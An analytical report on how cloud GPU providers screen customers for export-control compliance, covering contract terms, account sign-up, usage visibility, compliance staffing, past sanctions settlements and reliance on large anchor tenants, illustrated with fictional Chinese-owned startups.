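AWS has an additional policy for customers who use its AI services, such as ready-made models. The policy probably wouldn't apply to a company that rents a GPU server and trains a model with its own software, because that company isn't using one of these services.

### Why a clause is not evidence of a check

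These clauses are not evidence that providers check anything. AWS's agreement would read the same whether AWS checked the owners of every new customer against the Entity List or checked none of them.

Providers can also borrow clauses from each other. Whole sentences in the *Terms of Service* of Hot Aisle, a small GPU cloud, match CoreWeave's except for the company name. Crusoe's agreement closely follows Google Cloud's standard terms, including the 24 hours customers get to correct a banned use. Reusing good wording is reasonable, but a startup that adopts a hyperscaler's terms in an afternoon will need much longer to hire the staff and build the software to apply them.

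Some providers do claim to carry out checks. Lium, a small company that rents out GPUs connected to its network, says in its *Export Control and Sanctions Policy* that it runs "thorough checks" to keep out users in restricted areas. If these checks mainly cover users' locations, they would miss a Chinese-owned company that logs in from Singapore. Lium's word for the countries it excludes, "embargoed", is also ambiguous, because the US has a nearly complete trade embargo on Cuba but only an arms embargo on China.

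CoreWeave reserves the right to investigate suspected violations of its use policy but accepts "no obligation" to do so. AWS also writes that it "may" investigate. An older case suggests that much enforcement starts with a report from outside. In 2021, according to ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content*, the Washington Post found an Islamic State propaganda site on AWS, which then disabled it. AWS said at the time that its safety team acts quickly when it "is made aware" of abuse. A provider that waits for such reports about its GPU customers will receive few, because outsiders can't come across a training run the way a journalist can find a public website.

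The companies' terms leave most practical questions unanswered, including whether a provider repeats its list checks when a government adds names, how many customers it has turned away, and what Crusoe's compliance information consists of. Answering these would require records from the companies or an outside audit.

### Opening an account with a card

Customers can sign up in two main ways, which give a provider very different opportunities to ask questions. The quicker way is to open an account online and pay by card, which AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, Lambda and Nebius all offer in some form. *Section B · Product*, an outside profile of Lambda, describes customers signing up and starting machines within minutes, without talking to a salesperson.

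A payment card provides some evidence of identity, because the bank that issued it has probably checked the cardholder. But the cloud company mostly learns a name, a billing address and whether the payment works. If one of Marlow's founders uses an American card, the card details won't show any connection to Shenzhen.

AWS also assigns each account to a country to decide which of its subsidiaries signs the contract. It uses the customer's tax registration if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the billing address, unless the customer's card and contact address are both from another country. Marlow has a US tax number, so its account would be American. Orchard Vector, the fictional Singapore company whose ultimate parent has its head office in Hangzhou, would have a Singaporean account. These categories work well for tax but would be a misleading guide to who is a restricted-country customer.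 A company that wants to use AWS's Ningxia region inside China signs a different agreement with a Chinese operator, Western Cloud Data (2025).

#### How many GPUs before a person looks?

The hyperscalers set quotas on how much of each type of machine an account can use. A new account's quota for the most powerful GPU servers has often been zero, so the customer has to request an increase. AWS's service terms (2026) require the information in such requests to be accurate and complete. AWS can approve small increases automatically, while staff tend to review larger ones.

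A hyperscaler may therefore have a person look at the account before the customer gets even one server with its best GPUs. But quotas exist largely to prevent fraud and ration scarce machines. The reviewer needs to know whether Marlow will pay its bill and whether the region has eight spare servers, and has no particular reason to ask about Marlow's parent company.

Neoclouds are harder to compare. Lambda's on-demand machines have one to eight GPUs each, according to *Section B · Product*. If a new account could start eight of the largest machines, Marlow would have its 64 GPUs without speaking to anyone, so an account's total limit matters more than the number of GPUs in each machine.

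CoreWeave's terms instead set a cutoff based on the size of the monthly bill. CoreWeave charges bills under $20,000 to the customer's credit card and requires a bank transfer for larger ones. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, $20,000 pays for about nine GPUs running all month. Marlow's 64 GPUs would cost about $140,000 a month, so Marlow would have to pay by bank transfer. The transfer gives CoreWeave a better record of who is paying, though not necessarily of who owns the payer. The cutoff is a billing rule, and CoreWeave may well check new customers before they reach it.

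No provider appears to publish a GPU count above which it checks who owns a customer. But small accounts count toward a data center's legal threshold, and 95 Chinese-owned accounts with one eight-GPU H100 server each would together exceed that threshold.

### Negotiating a contract for a reserved cluster

A customer that wants hundreds or thousands of GPUs for a fixed term usually negotiates. It describes its needs to a salesperson, lawyers on both sides go over the terms, and someone with authority signs an order form.

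The table compares what each route is likely to reveal. Much of it is inferred from how the two kinds of sale work, because providers rarely publish their internal screening steps.

| Check | Card account | Reserved cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Email, card, billing address | Legal name, registered address, authority of the person signing |
| Government lists | The customer's promise, perhaps automated name matching | The same promise, with time for staff to check |
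| Ownership | Possibly no question at all | May come up in a credit check |
| Purpose | A few lines in a quota request | Part of the discussion about size and design |
| First review by a person | When the customer wants a higher quota, or after a warning sign | Before signing |

A provider may learn who owns a customer even if it isn't trying to find out. If it doubts that Marlow can pay for six months, it might ask for Marlow's accounts or a guarantee from its parent, and would then learn about the company in Shenzhen. But if Marlow offers to pay everything in advance, the provider has no financial reason to ask. A credit check is therefore a poor substitute for a rule requiring someone to identify the parent.

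CoreWeave has made public redacted versions of two negotiated contracts. In its *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave, OpenAI promises that it has identified itself accurately, that it is not on any US list of prohibited parties, and that it is not located in a country under Treasury sanctions. Meta's *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave has much the same clauses. Neither company promises anything about its owners. This matters little for two famous American companies, but it means that the trade clauses in these enormous contracts closely resemble those that any customer accepts with a click.

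The contracts differ more in what CoreWeave can do later. Under its standard terms, CoreWeave can cut off a reserved customer as soon as it discovers a material violation. It can suspend OpenAI only in a few situations, such as a law enforcement order, a binding demand from a regulator or an agreed outage. It cannot do so because it suspects OpenAI is misusing the chips. CoreWeave has more freedom with Meta, whose service it can limit temporarily to protect its network or comply with a government request.

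Both contracts restrict renting the service out to others, but OpenAI can use the chips to serve its own customers. CoreWeave screens OpenAI, and OpenAI has to screen the people who use ChatGPT. This division is reasonable when the tenant sells a finished product, but it would be riskier if the tenant gave its customers direct control of the GPUs.

A provider probably learns more about a customer at the start when the two negotiate a contract, but the largest customers may secure terms that leave the provider with fewer powers afterward. A smaller tenant is unlikely to get the terms OpenAI got.

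### What a provider can see while the chips are running

What a provider can see of a customer's work depends mainly on the product.

| Product | What the provider can normally see | What it normally can't or doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Servers rented, hours, power use, hardware faults, volume of network traffic | Programs, files, the purpose of each job |
| Virtual machine | The same, plus when each machine starts and stops and how busy it is | Programs and files inside the machine |
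| Managed cluster | The same, plus the size, length and often the name of each job | The code and data, unless the customer shares them |
| Managed AI service | Requests and answers that pass through the provider's software | What the customer does with the answers |

Before any chips are switched on, a provider can use billing data to estimate roughly how much computation a customer could do at most. If Orchard Vector rents 2,000 H100s for a year, it has about 17.5 million GPU-hours. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order.

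A customer with a reserved cluster pays the same whether the chips are busy or idle, but power use helps show whether they are busy and what kind of work they are doing. A long training run tends to keep all of a cluster's GPUs near full power for days or weeks, with short dips when the software saves its progress. A cluster that answers questions from the public is usually busier by day than by night. Network traffic also helps distinguish the two. Training moves huge amounts of data between the servers and relatively little in or out of the building, while a public service has many small connections to the outside.

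A provider could probably tell from signs like these that Marlow is training something, but not whether the model transcribes calls to an insurance company or intercepted military radio. It also couldn't easily distinguish a language model from one of the recommender systems that the remote access rule exempts. A customer that expects scrutiny could disguise its pattern of use, though this would waste some of the computing power it pays for.

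Providers have more ways to check customers who use managed services. AWS may apply automated abuse detection to the services that run on Bedrock, its platform for ready-made AI models. Its promise not to look at customer content also doesn't cover the names and labels that customers give their machines, because AWS doesn't count these as content. A label such as "speech-training-3" would be weak evidence for Marlow's story, since anyone can type it.

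Contracts can limit a provider to observing less than its equipment allows. OpenAI rents bare metal from CoreWeave, which may collect only the statistics it needs to do its job, such as uptime, error rates and how much of the capacity is in use. These statistics must not be enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. Meta lets CoreWeave monitor its use more generally, as long as the statistics exclude Meta's data and don't identify Meta. Smaller customers have less protection. Crusoe's privacy notice, for example, allows the company to use data about the service to detect fraud and abuse.

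How much a provider can see of what a customer runs depends more on the product than on whether the provider is a neocloud. A hyperscaler that rents out bare metal sees about as little as CoreWeave does, while a neocloud that runs the customer's scheduler sees more.

### Reasons not to look further

CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to examine OpenAI's data for material that is subject to legal requirements. There are good reasons for this, though out of context it might look like a way to avoid finding out about misuse.

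The main argument against closer inspection of customers' files is security. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that a developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. If a provider's staff could open customers' files to check for misuse, a dishonest employee could copy them, and so could a hacker who broke into the inspection system. Closer inspection could therefore help China or another rival obtain American models, which security officials want to prevent.

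Customers also store other people's private information. Marlow's training data would include recorded phone calls, and a hospital's would include medical records. Privacy law limits who may look at these and why. Customers of the hyperscalers also worry about competition, because the hyperscalers sell their own AI models. AWS promises not to use customers' content, or data about how an identifiable account uses its services, to compete with them.

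Even a provider with full access might not learn the end use, because the code that trains a speech model does not show who will use the model two years later. Inspection would be more useful for catching crude deception, such as a customer that claims to be training a recommendation model but is training a chatbot.

A provider that agrees not to look at customers' files may still worry about BIS's warning against "self-blinding". How far a privacy clause could count as self-blinding seems to be an open question. For most customers it shouldn't matter, because a provider can find out where the ultimate parent is headquartered without opening the customer's files. Privacy is therefore a poor reason for not knowing who the customer is, even though it is a good reason to know little about the customer's work.

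Providers can also ask customers for evidence. AWS can require customers to supply information about their content to show that they comply with its terms, and CoreWeave can ask trial customers for trade documents. A provider that doubted Marlow's story could ask for a demonstration of the speech model or the name of a call center that plans to use it. An honest startup could usually answer within a day or two.

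Heim and Egan argued that governments could do a good deal with billing data alone, and with no new loss of privacy, since providers already collect it. They suggested that US providers report every six months how much computing they had sold to each region of the world. A sudden rise in small Chinese orders might then show that developers were splitting up their work to avoid attention.

They also proposed a way to find customers who spread their work over several clouds. It uses private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. AWS and CoreWeave could each enter the customers close to a reporting threshold, and would learn only which of them were also using a lot of computing at the other company. But the method has to match identities. If Marlow's founders rented a second cluster through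 a company with another name, the two providers would find no match unless both had traced the ownership to Shenzhen.

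## Compliance staff and budgets

Screening requires people to ask customers for ownership charts, check possible matches with government lists and decide when to turn a customer away. The number of people who do this work at each cloud company is hard to find. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in mid-2025 and Amazon had more than 1.5 million, many of them in warehouses, but these totals don't show how many review GPU customers.

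Job advertisements and the names of compliance officers don't show how many compliance staff a company has either. A company that advertises for a trade-compliance manager may be hiring its first or replacing one of many, and a chief compliance officer may lead a department or work alone.

### What CoreWeave discloses

As a listed company, CoreWeave has to publish more about itself than a privately owned neocloud does. It had 881 employees when it went public in March 2025, according to Renaissance Capital, a firm that tracks stock market listings. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists 2,189 at the end of that year, about two and a half times as many. The number of customers that had committed to spend at least $1 million grew by about the same factor in 2025, so CoreWeave kept roughly the same number of employees per large customer, though the share of employees who screen customers could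 have gone up or down.

CoreWeave breaks down its headcount by country. Where it discusses regulation, it mentions "compliance programs" but not how many people run them. It says the cost of complying with government regulations, including those on energy and the environment, has not been material so far. That is consistent with quite a large compliance team, because thirty reviewers at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $6 million, or about 0.1% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue of about $5 billion. CoreWeave also expects that new rules, including export controls, may require material spending in future.

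CoreWeave's quarterly accounts also reveal little about its compliance spending. Spending on sales and marketing rose from $11 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $69 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Over the same period, general and administrative costs, which usually include legal and compliance staff, fell from $175 million to $164 million. That fall may not reflect a cut in compliance spending, because the stock market listing probably inflated the 2025 administrative costs. The listing led CoreWeave to record $177 million of share-based pay across the company.

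In the annual report, CoreWeave also tells investors that it has procedures for complying with trade laws but can't be sure that they are "fully effective". Lawyers include passages like this to protect a company from lawsuits, so it is not an admission that the procedures are weak. CoreWeave warns more specifically that companies it buys may lack equivalent controls and may keep using their old processes for a while. Their existing customers could then become CoreWeave's customers without going through its usual checks. CoreWeave has bought several software companies, including Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers.

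#### Weak accounting controls

When CoreWeave filed to go public, it disclosed "material weaknesses" that affected its financial reporting and IT systems (Fortune, 2025). A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in its accounts will not be caught in time. CoreWeave had too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations, had poor controls over the software behind its accounts, and did not sufficiently separate duties that different people should perform. It attributed these problems partly to rapid growth. They had not led to a material error in its accounts, but CoreWeave had not fixed them by the end of March 2026.

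These weaknesses concern the systems that produce CoreWeave's financial statements, so they don't show that it screens customers badly. But a company that grew too fast to hire enough accountants may also have too few compliance staff. Separation of duties matters in screening too. A salesperson who earns a commission on a contract shouldn't also decide whether the customer's name matches one on the Entity List.

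CoreWeave may look worse than its rivals partly because it has to disclose more. US securities law requires listed companies to report weak financial controls, and CoreWeave expects its auditor to first test these controls for its 2026 annual report. No comparable law requires a cloud company to report weak customer screening.

### Fixed costs and the cost of reviewing alerts

To screen customers, a provider needs software to match names against government lists, lawyers to interpret the rules, and written procedures. These costs are largely fixed, although some software vendors charge for each search. A provider with 50 customers needs much the same legal advice on the remote access rule as one with 5,000. But the work of reviewing alerts grows with the number of customers, because each new name can resemble one on a list.

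The table compares two fictional companies. All the numbers are invented, and each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year.

| | Neocloud | Hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | 500 | 2,000,000 |
| Reviewers | 3 | 300 |
| Accounts per reviewer | 167 | 6,667 |
| Review time available per account each year | 10.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Software and legal advice per year | $300,000 | $6 million |
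| Reviewers, at $150,000 each | $450,000 | $45 million |
| Total cost per account | $1,500 | $25.50 |
| Fixed costs as a share of the total | 40% | 12% |

The hyperscaler has a hundred times as many reviewers as the neocloud but a fortieth of the time for each account, 16 minutes instead of 10.8 hours. A reviewer at the neocloud could probably trace Orchard Vector, the fictional Singapore company, to its parent's head office in Hangzhou, while one at the hyperscaler might get as far as the Singapore company register.

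But the hyperscaler doesn't need to divide its time equally. Most of its accounts may run websites or store files and never use an advanced GPU. If its software could narrow the accounts needing human review to 50,000, or 2.5% of the total, each would also get 10.8 hours. The hyperscaler's screening therefore depends heavily on how accurately its software selects accounts for review. The software could easily miss small Chinese-owned accounts that together exceed the legal threshold at a data center, since none of them looks important alone.

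Companies choose how to set the software partly based on the cost of reviewing alerts. Suppose it flags 1% of accounts at both companies, and a looser setting that also catches misspelled names would flag 2%. If each alert takes half an hour to review, the looser setting would add two and a half hours of work a year at the neocloud and 10,000 hours at the hyperscaler, which is a year's work for five to six people. The hyperscaler can afford to pay them, but it has a stronger reason than the neocloud to choose the setting that produces fewer alerts.

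Fixed costs are highest per customer for small providers. A regional provider with 20 customers that paid the same $300,000 for software and legal advice would spend $15,000 per customer before hiring any reviewers. Whether a provider can afford screening also depends on how much its customers pay. The neocloud's $1,500 per customer is trivial compared with the $840,000 or so that Marlow Speech would pay for 64 GPUs over six months. But if the neocloud's 500 customers paid only $1,000 a month each, screening would cost an eighth of its revenue. Screening is therefore probably hardest to afford for small providers whose customers spend little, such as some online marketplaces, rather than for neoclouds in general.

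### Where Amazon's and Microsoft's screening failed

Amazon and Microsoft have both paid penalties for screening failures despite their ample staff and money, which suggests that more resources don't reliably lead to better screening. However, neither case was about renting out GPUs.

In July 2020, Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. OFAC (2020) found that between 2011 and 2018 Amazon had served people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, as well as people on its sanctions list. Most of the orders were for cheap retail goods, worth about $269,000 in total, and OFAC does not mention AWS.

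The main problem was Amazon's automated screening. It did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", because it recognized neither the city nor the alternative spelling of Crimea. It also missed orders shipped to Iranian embassies in other countries. In several hundred cases, it missed the correctly spelled names and addresses of people on OFAC's list. Amazon then improved the software, created additional screening lists of its own and updated how it blocked internet addresses in sanctioned places. It also trained staff and added "significant headcount" to its compliance teams.

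Microsoft's case was larger. In April 2023, it agreed to pay the Treasury and Commerce departments about $3.3 million in total. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, involving about $12.1 million in sales of software licenses and related services through distributors and resellers. Some of the services, such as software activation, ran on Microsoft's servers, but customers were not renting computing power.

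Microsoft often didn't know who the final customer was, because its resellers had not told it. When it did know, its screening did not combine the customer's name, address and tax number, which were held in different databases. It was sometimes slow to recheck existing customers after OFAC changed its list. It also missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese script, and companies that were not on the list but were owned 50% or more by parties that were.

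Some employees in Russia also evaded the checks. Microsoft's screening had rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian oil and gas company, but the employees arranged orders for it under a pseudonym. BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes seven further sales that involved two organizations on the Entity List. One was United Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds warships for the Russian navy. Employees placed orders in the names of unlisted parties or added licenses to the agreements of unlisted affiliates.

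Microsoft closed the sanctioned customers' accounts and disciplined or dismissed the employees involved. It began to collect screening data from a customer's first contact and to check the data continuously, instead of only at each sale. It also set up a team of investigators who between them know 16 foreign languages, including Russian, Chinese, Farsi and Arabic. Compliance staff independent of the sales department now test the company's controls every quarter.

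### Would more staff have helped?

Adding reviewers would not by itself have prevented most of Amazon's failures, because reviewers never see an order that the software doesn't flag. It would not have helped much with Microsoft's resellers either, unless someone had also required the resellers to name their customers. The pseudonym got past a check that had worked the first time. To catch it, Microsoft needed people outside the Russian sales team who had the authority and a reason to look again.

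Staff numbers still matter. Both companies expanded their compliance resources afterward, and preventing some of Microsoft's failures would have required people with particular skills. Someone who reads Chinese can search a Chinese company register and find an owner that a search for the English name would miss. A neocloud with three reviewers is unlikely to cover many languages. It can buy ownership research and use translation software, but someone still has to notice that a customer requires the extra work.

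The settlements also don't show that large companies screen worse than small ones. Amazon handles billions of transactions a year, so $269,000 of prohibited business over seven years was a tiny share of its sales. A company with so many customers will make some mistakes even if its error rate is very low.

GPU rental companies could easily run into several of Microsoft's problems, including resellers that don't name their customers and slow rechecks after a list changes. Scattered records are probably a bigger problem for a hyperscaler, which has many products and decades of old databases, than for a neocloud with a few hundred customers. Neither case tested whether a company could trace an otherwise lawful customer to its ultimate parent, which matters most under the remote access rule.

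### Why a clean record is weak evidence

A neocloud that has never faced a similar case does not necessarily screen well. OFAC lists only 16 penalties and settlements for 2020, across all industries. It can also close a case with a warning letter that outsiders usually don't see.

Cases also take a long time. Microsoft's first apparent violation came almost eleven years before its settlement, and its last, in April 2019, came four years before it. CoreWeave has been a large company for only a few years. If a neocloud broke sanctions law in 2025 and its case took as long as Microsoft's, the public might not hear about it until 2029 or later.

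The law is another reason to expect few cases involving Chinese customers. A provider that asked its customers nothing in 2024, well before the remote access rule, might have a clean record because it had few rules to break.

The size of the penalties suggests that fines alone give companies little reason to spend more on screening. Amazon paid less than the assumed annual cost of one reviewer in the example above. The legal maximum was more than $1 billion, but OFAC reduced the amount because Amazon had reported the violations itself and OFAC did not consider them egregious. A provider that hides violations, or commits more serious ones, could pay far more and could also lose access to new chips.

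Both cases also depended on the companies investigating themselves. Microsoft found its violations by reviewing old sales on its own initiative. It then examined thousands of past transactions and hired more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to read correspondence. A neocloud whose three reviewers spend all their time on new customers may never do such a review, and could keep a cleaner public record than Microsoft simply because nobody has checked its past sales.

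## How dependence on a few large tenants changes screening

Three reviewers can screen customers thoroughly if most of a company's chips go to a handful of them, as happens at many neoclouds. These neoclouds rely on anchor tenants, customers so large that a provider's revenue or financing depends on them. But a provider may hesitate to question a customer whose payments cover the provider's debts.

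### Shares of revenue

Microsoft accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to CoreWeave's annual report. The report names Microsoft only for that year, but a table identifies each customer that provided at least 10% of revenue by letter. The row with 67% in 2025 shows 62% in 2024 and 35% in 2023, and presumably refers to Microsoft in all three years. Two other customers provided at least 10% of revenue in 2023, with 21% and 17%, but no other customer did in 2025.

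CoreWeave's dependence on its largest customer then fell quickly.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1.37 billion | 67% ($915 million) | Under 10% |
| March 2026 | $2.08 billion | 45% ($935 million) | 20% ($416 million) |
| June 2026 | $2.58 billion | 36% ($927 million) | 26% ($670 million) |
| September 2026 | $3.66 billion | 24% ($879 million) | 30% ($1,098 million) |

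The March shares are from CoreWeave's quarterly report. Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, took the others from later filings and warns that CoreWeave can reassign the customer letters, so the customer at 67% and the customer at 24% may be different companies. They appear to be the same company. For the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave reported 33% for Customer A and 26% for Customer B. The quarterly amounts in the table add up to these shares, which they would not if CoreWeave had reassigned the letters during the year. The match is also good evidence that the 30% figure is right.

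The same row of the September filing puts Customer A at 67% a year earlier, and only Microsoft was that large a customer in 2025, so Customer A appears to be Microsoft. It seems to have kept paying about $900 million a quarter while CoreWeave's sales to other customers grew. Customer B may be OpenAI or Meta, since CoreWeave expected both to become significant customers.

Nebius's largest customer provided 33% of its revenue in the September 2026 quarter, according to Sean. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026) reports revenue of $981 million, so that share is about $324 million. The 33% figure has no cross-check like the one for CoreWeave's share, so it is less certain.

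### Shares of future orders

Signed contracts for future service show who will probably be using a provider's chips in a few years, and those customers can differ a lot from the ones who account for its revenue now.

CoreWeave's order backlog was less concentrated than its revenue. At the end of 2025, no customer accounted for more than 35% of the backlog, down from 85% a year earlier. The backlog has since grown from $66.8 billion to $132.5 billion, so this share may have changed again.

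Nebius's revenue looks fairly diverse, but it will depend heavily on Meta and Microsoft once Nebius delivers what they have ordered. Nebius had more than $45 billion in long-term contracts by mid-2026, including one with Meta for up to $27 billion, according to Visible Alpha (2026). Meta could account for about 60% of these orders. Most of the rest comes from a Microsoft contract worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion (Converge Digest, *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract*, 2025).

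Individual contracts give only a rough idea of how much Lambda, Nscale and Crusoe depend on their largest tenants. Anthropic has committed $35 billion to Lambda and $45 billion to Nscale. Each commitment is larger than the whole neocloud industry's revenue in 2025, so Anthropic probably dominates both companies' future orders. Oracle is the only tenant at Crusoe's Abilene campus, but this doesn't show how much of Crusoe's total revenue Oracle provides.

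Hyperscalers also have very large contracts with AI labs. No customer provided more than 10% of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2025. But in January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in future commercial orders. Those orders include ordinary business software, so OpenAI's share of Microsoft's orders for GPU capacity is probably higher.

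| Provider | Largest customer's share of revenue | Largest customer's share of future orders |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 67% in 2025; 30% in the September 2026 quarter | At most 35% at the end of 2025 |
| Nebius | 33% in the September 2026 quarter | Up to about 60% in mid-2026 |
| Microsoft | At most 10% in the year to June 2025 | About 45% at the end of 2025 |

AWS depends less on large tenants. Its first large contract with OpenAI, signed in November 2025, was for $38 billion over seven years. That averages about $5.4 billion a year, or about 3% of AWS's current annual revenue. Google has a contract worth tens of billions of dollars to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its own AI chips.

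A single AI lab can dominate the order book of either a neocloud or a hyperscaler, but the hyperscaler has more income from other sources. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) argues that hyperscalers pay for data centers with cash from their businesses, while neoclouds need someone else's money. This is a simplification, because hyperscalers borrow too, but Microsoft could lose OpenAI as a customer and still pay its debts.

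### Does concentration make screening easier?

The argument that it does is short:

1. Most of a neocloud's capacity goes to a few tenants.
2. Providers examine large contracts closely.
3. So most of a neocloud's capacity goes to customers it has examined closely.

The revenue figures broadly support the premise about capacity. They may understate large customers' share of it, because a customer that rents 50,000 GPUs for five years usually pays less per GPU than one that rents eight for a week. But CoreWeave fits the description less well than it used to. Its two largest customers provided 54% of revenue in the September 2026 quarter, and the other 46%, about $1.7 billion, came from customers that each provided less than 10%.

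CoreWeave's table of major customers leaves out many that could matter for export controls. It lists only customers that accounted for at least 10 percent of that quarter's revenue, or $366 million. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a customer could rent more than 55,000 GPUs for the whole quarter and still not appear in the table, while the remote access rule's threshold is 758 H100s.

Providers examine large contracts closely, but mostly to find out whether the tenant will pay. Customers with commitments provided 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, typically under "take-or-pay" contracts, which require payment whether or not the customer uses the chips. CoreWeave borrows against these contracts, and was planning another such loan in November 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). A credit check might not screen out a large internet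 company in Hangzhou, which could also have excellent credit.

When the tenant is Microsoft or Meta, the provider can confirm its identity and ownership in minutes, but still has to find out who else will use the chips. A provider can therefore know its largest tenants well without knowing their users.

### An example with 100,000 GPUs

Suppose a neocloud has 100,000 H100s outside the United States. One tenant rents 67% of them, the same as Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and 500 other customers rent the rest.

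| | Anchor tenant | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 1 | 500 |
| Total GPUs | 67,000 | 33,000 |
| Average GPUs per customer | 67,000 | 66 |
| Total as a multiple of the legal threshold | 88 | 44 |

By checking one company, the provider learns who rents two-thirds of its chips. But the remaining third, rented by 500 customers, still totals about 44 times the threshold. If twelve average-sized customers, or 2.4% of the 500, had Chinese parent companies and used the same data center or linked ones, they would together exceed the threshold. Five average customers would use about as many GPU-hours in a year as DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model.

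Real customers vary more in size. If the ten largest of the 500 rented half of the 33,000 GPUs, they would have 1,650 each, and any one could exceed the threshold alone. The provider would cover 83.5% of its chips by checking these ten and the anchor tenant. The other 490 customers would have about 34 GPUs each. None would look important, but 23 of them together could exceed the threshold.

The provider could check all 500 customers. At the $1,500 per customer assumed earlier, this would cost less than 0.1% of the roughly $870 million they would pay each year at $3 per GPU-hour.

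The anchor tenant saves the provider some screening work. If the tenant's 67,000 GPUs went to customers of average size instead, the provider would have about 1,000 more companies to check. But its 500 other customers need just as much checking as they would without the anchor tenant, and having a famous main customer is not evidence that a provider screens the others well.

### When a hyperscaler screens a neocloud's users

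The example counts the anchor tenant as one customer, but an anchor tenant can be a cloud company with many customers of its own. Microsoft could use the chips it rents from CoreWeave for its own products, for an AI lab such as OpenAI, or for ordinary Azure customers. CoreWeave's accounts show how much Microsoft pays but not how it divides the chips among these uses.

Suppose Marlow Speech, the fictional startup with a parent company in Shenzhen, opens an Azure account and Microsoft runs its work on servers in a CoreWeave data center. Marlow accepts Microsoft's terms, pays Microsoft and asks it for a higher quota. CoreWeave can see that the servers are busy but has no reason to know that Marlow exists.

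In this case, a hyperscaler's screening determines who can use a neocloud's chips. CoreWeave's sign-up procedure doesn't affect Marlow, however strict it is. Up to two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 could have come from chips whose users Microsoft screened. Nebius's contract with Microsoft could have the same effect, even though Nebius is Dutch and may screen customers quite differently.

Whether this improves screening depends on the tenant. Microsoft knows more than CoreWeave does about the people who log in to Azure, but it also has far more customers to review. CoreWeave would be in the position Microsoft was in before its 2023 settlement, when resellers didn't tell Microsoft who their customers were. If the anchor tenant were a small marketplace for rented GPUs, the neocloud would be handing screening to a company with even fewer reviewers than it has.

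The anchor tenant's screening mistakes also affect more chips than the neocloud's. In the example above, suppose the neocloud and its anchor tenant each wrongly approve users for 2% of the chips whose users they screen. The neocloud's mistakes would affect 660 GPUs and the tenant's would affect 1,340. More careful checks on the anchor tenant itself would not reduce either number.

#### Who counts the Chinese-owned users?

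Layering causes a practical problem under the remote access rule, which also covers access through a reseller. Suppose Azure customers with Chinese parents use 500 H100s in one of CoreWeave's European data centers, while CoreWeave's own Chinese-owned customers use another 400 there. The total exceeds the threshold, but neither company would discover this from its own records.

CoreWeave could ask Microsoft to name its users, but Microsoft has a commercial reason to refuse. CoreWeave's annual report describes the hyperscalers as its main competitors, and several of them are also its customers. A list of Azure customers that need many GPUs would be very useful to CoreWeave's sales team.

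A better solution might be for Microsoft to report each month the total processing performance that restricted-country customers use at each data center. CoreWeave could add its own customers' total and see how close the site was to the threshold, without learning the names of Microsoft's customers. An outside auditor could check Microsoft's number. This would still depend on Microsoft tracing its customers' ownership correctly, but both companies would be counting usage toward the same limit.

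If Microsoft declined to provide even this information, CoreWeave would have to consider BIS's warning against "self-blinding". Microsoft's good reputation makes its answer more credible but doesn't excuse CoreWeave from asking.

### Can a provider refuse its largest tenant?

A provider that finds a serious problem with an anchor tenant may not be able to afford to act on it. Dina reports that CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the September 2026 quarter. Customer A, probably Microsoft, provided about $879 million in revenue. CoreWeave's operating income was only $207 million, and most of its costs, such as rent and depreciation, would continue if a large tenant left.

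Under some of CoreWeave's loans, money from customers goes first to operating expenses, fees and scheduled debt payments, and CoreWeave gets the rest only if it meets certain conditions. If it suspended a tenant whose contract supported a loan, it could soon be in trouble with its lenders as well.

Dependence can also affect whether a provider accepts a customer at all. A new neocloud may need one large contract to get its first loan, so turning that customer down could leave it with no business. In March 2025, CoreWeave issued $350 million of shares to a "strategic customer" in connection with a contract, which shows how much a provider may offer to win one. The pressure is greatest on a regional provider with only one major tenant, such as a Malaysian company that relies on ByteDance.

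A large tenant also needs its provider, especially when chips are scarce. CoreWeave's management said its prices rose about 25% in July 2026 and another 10% later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. If a tenant with an old contract left, CoreWeave might be able to rent out the same chips for more. But it would need time to find customers for tens of thousands of GPUs, and it couldn't count on higher prices once supply caught up with demand.

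The provider also needs a steady supply of new chips, which BIS could cut off. CoreWeave can't fulfill $132.5 billion of orders without that supply. In principle, this risk is a stronger reason to enforce the rules than any one tenant's revenue is to ignore them. But a provider that suspends a tenant will almost certainly lose that revenue, whereas BIS may never discover a violation.

A provider also rarely needs to refuse a whole tenant. If Microsoft had an unlawful customer on CoreWeave's servers, CoreWeave would only need Microsoft to remove that customer. Microsoft would probably agree, because it would lose only a little revenue and avoid a legal problem of its own. This argument is weaker when the tenant itself is the problem, as when a customer from a restricted country rents an entire data center.

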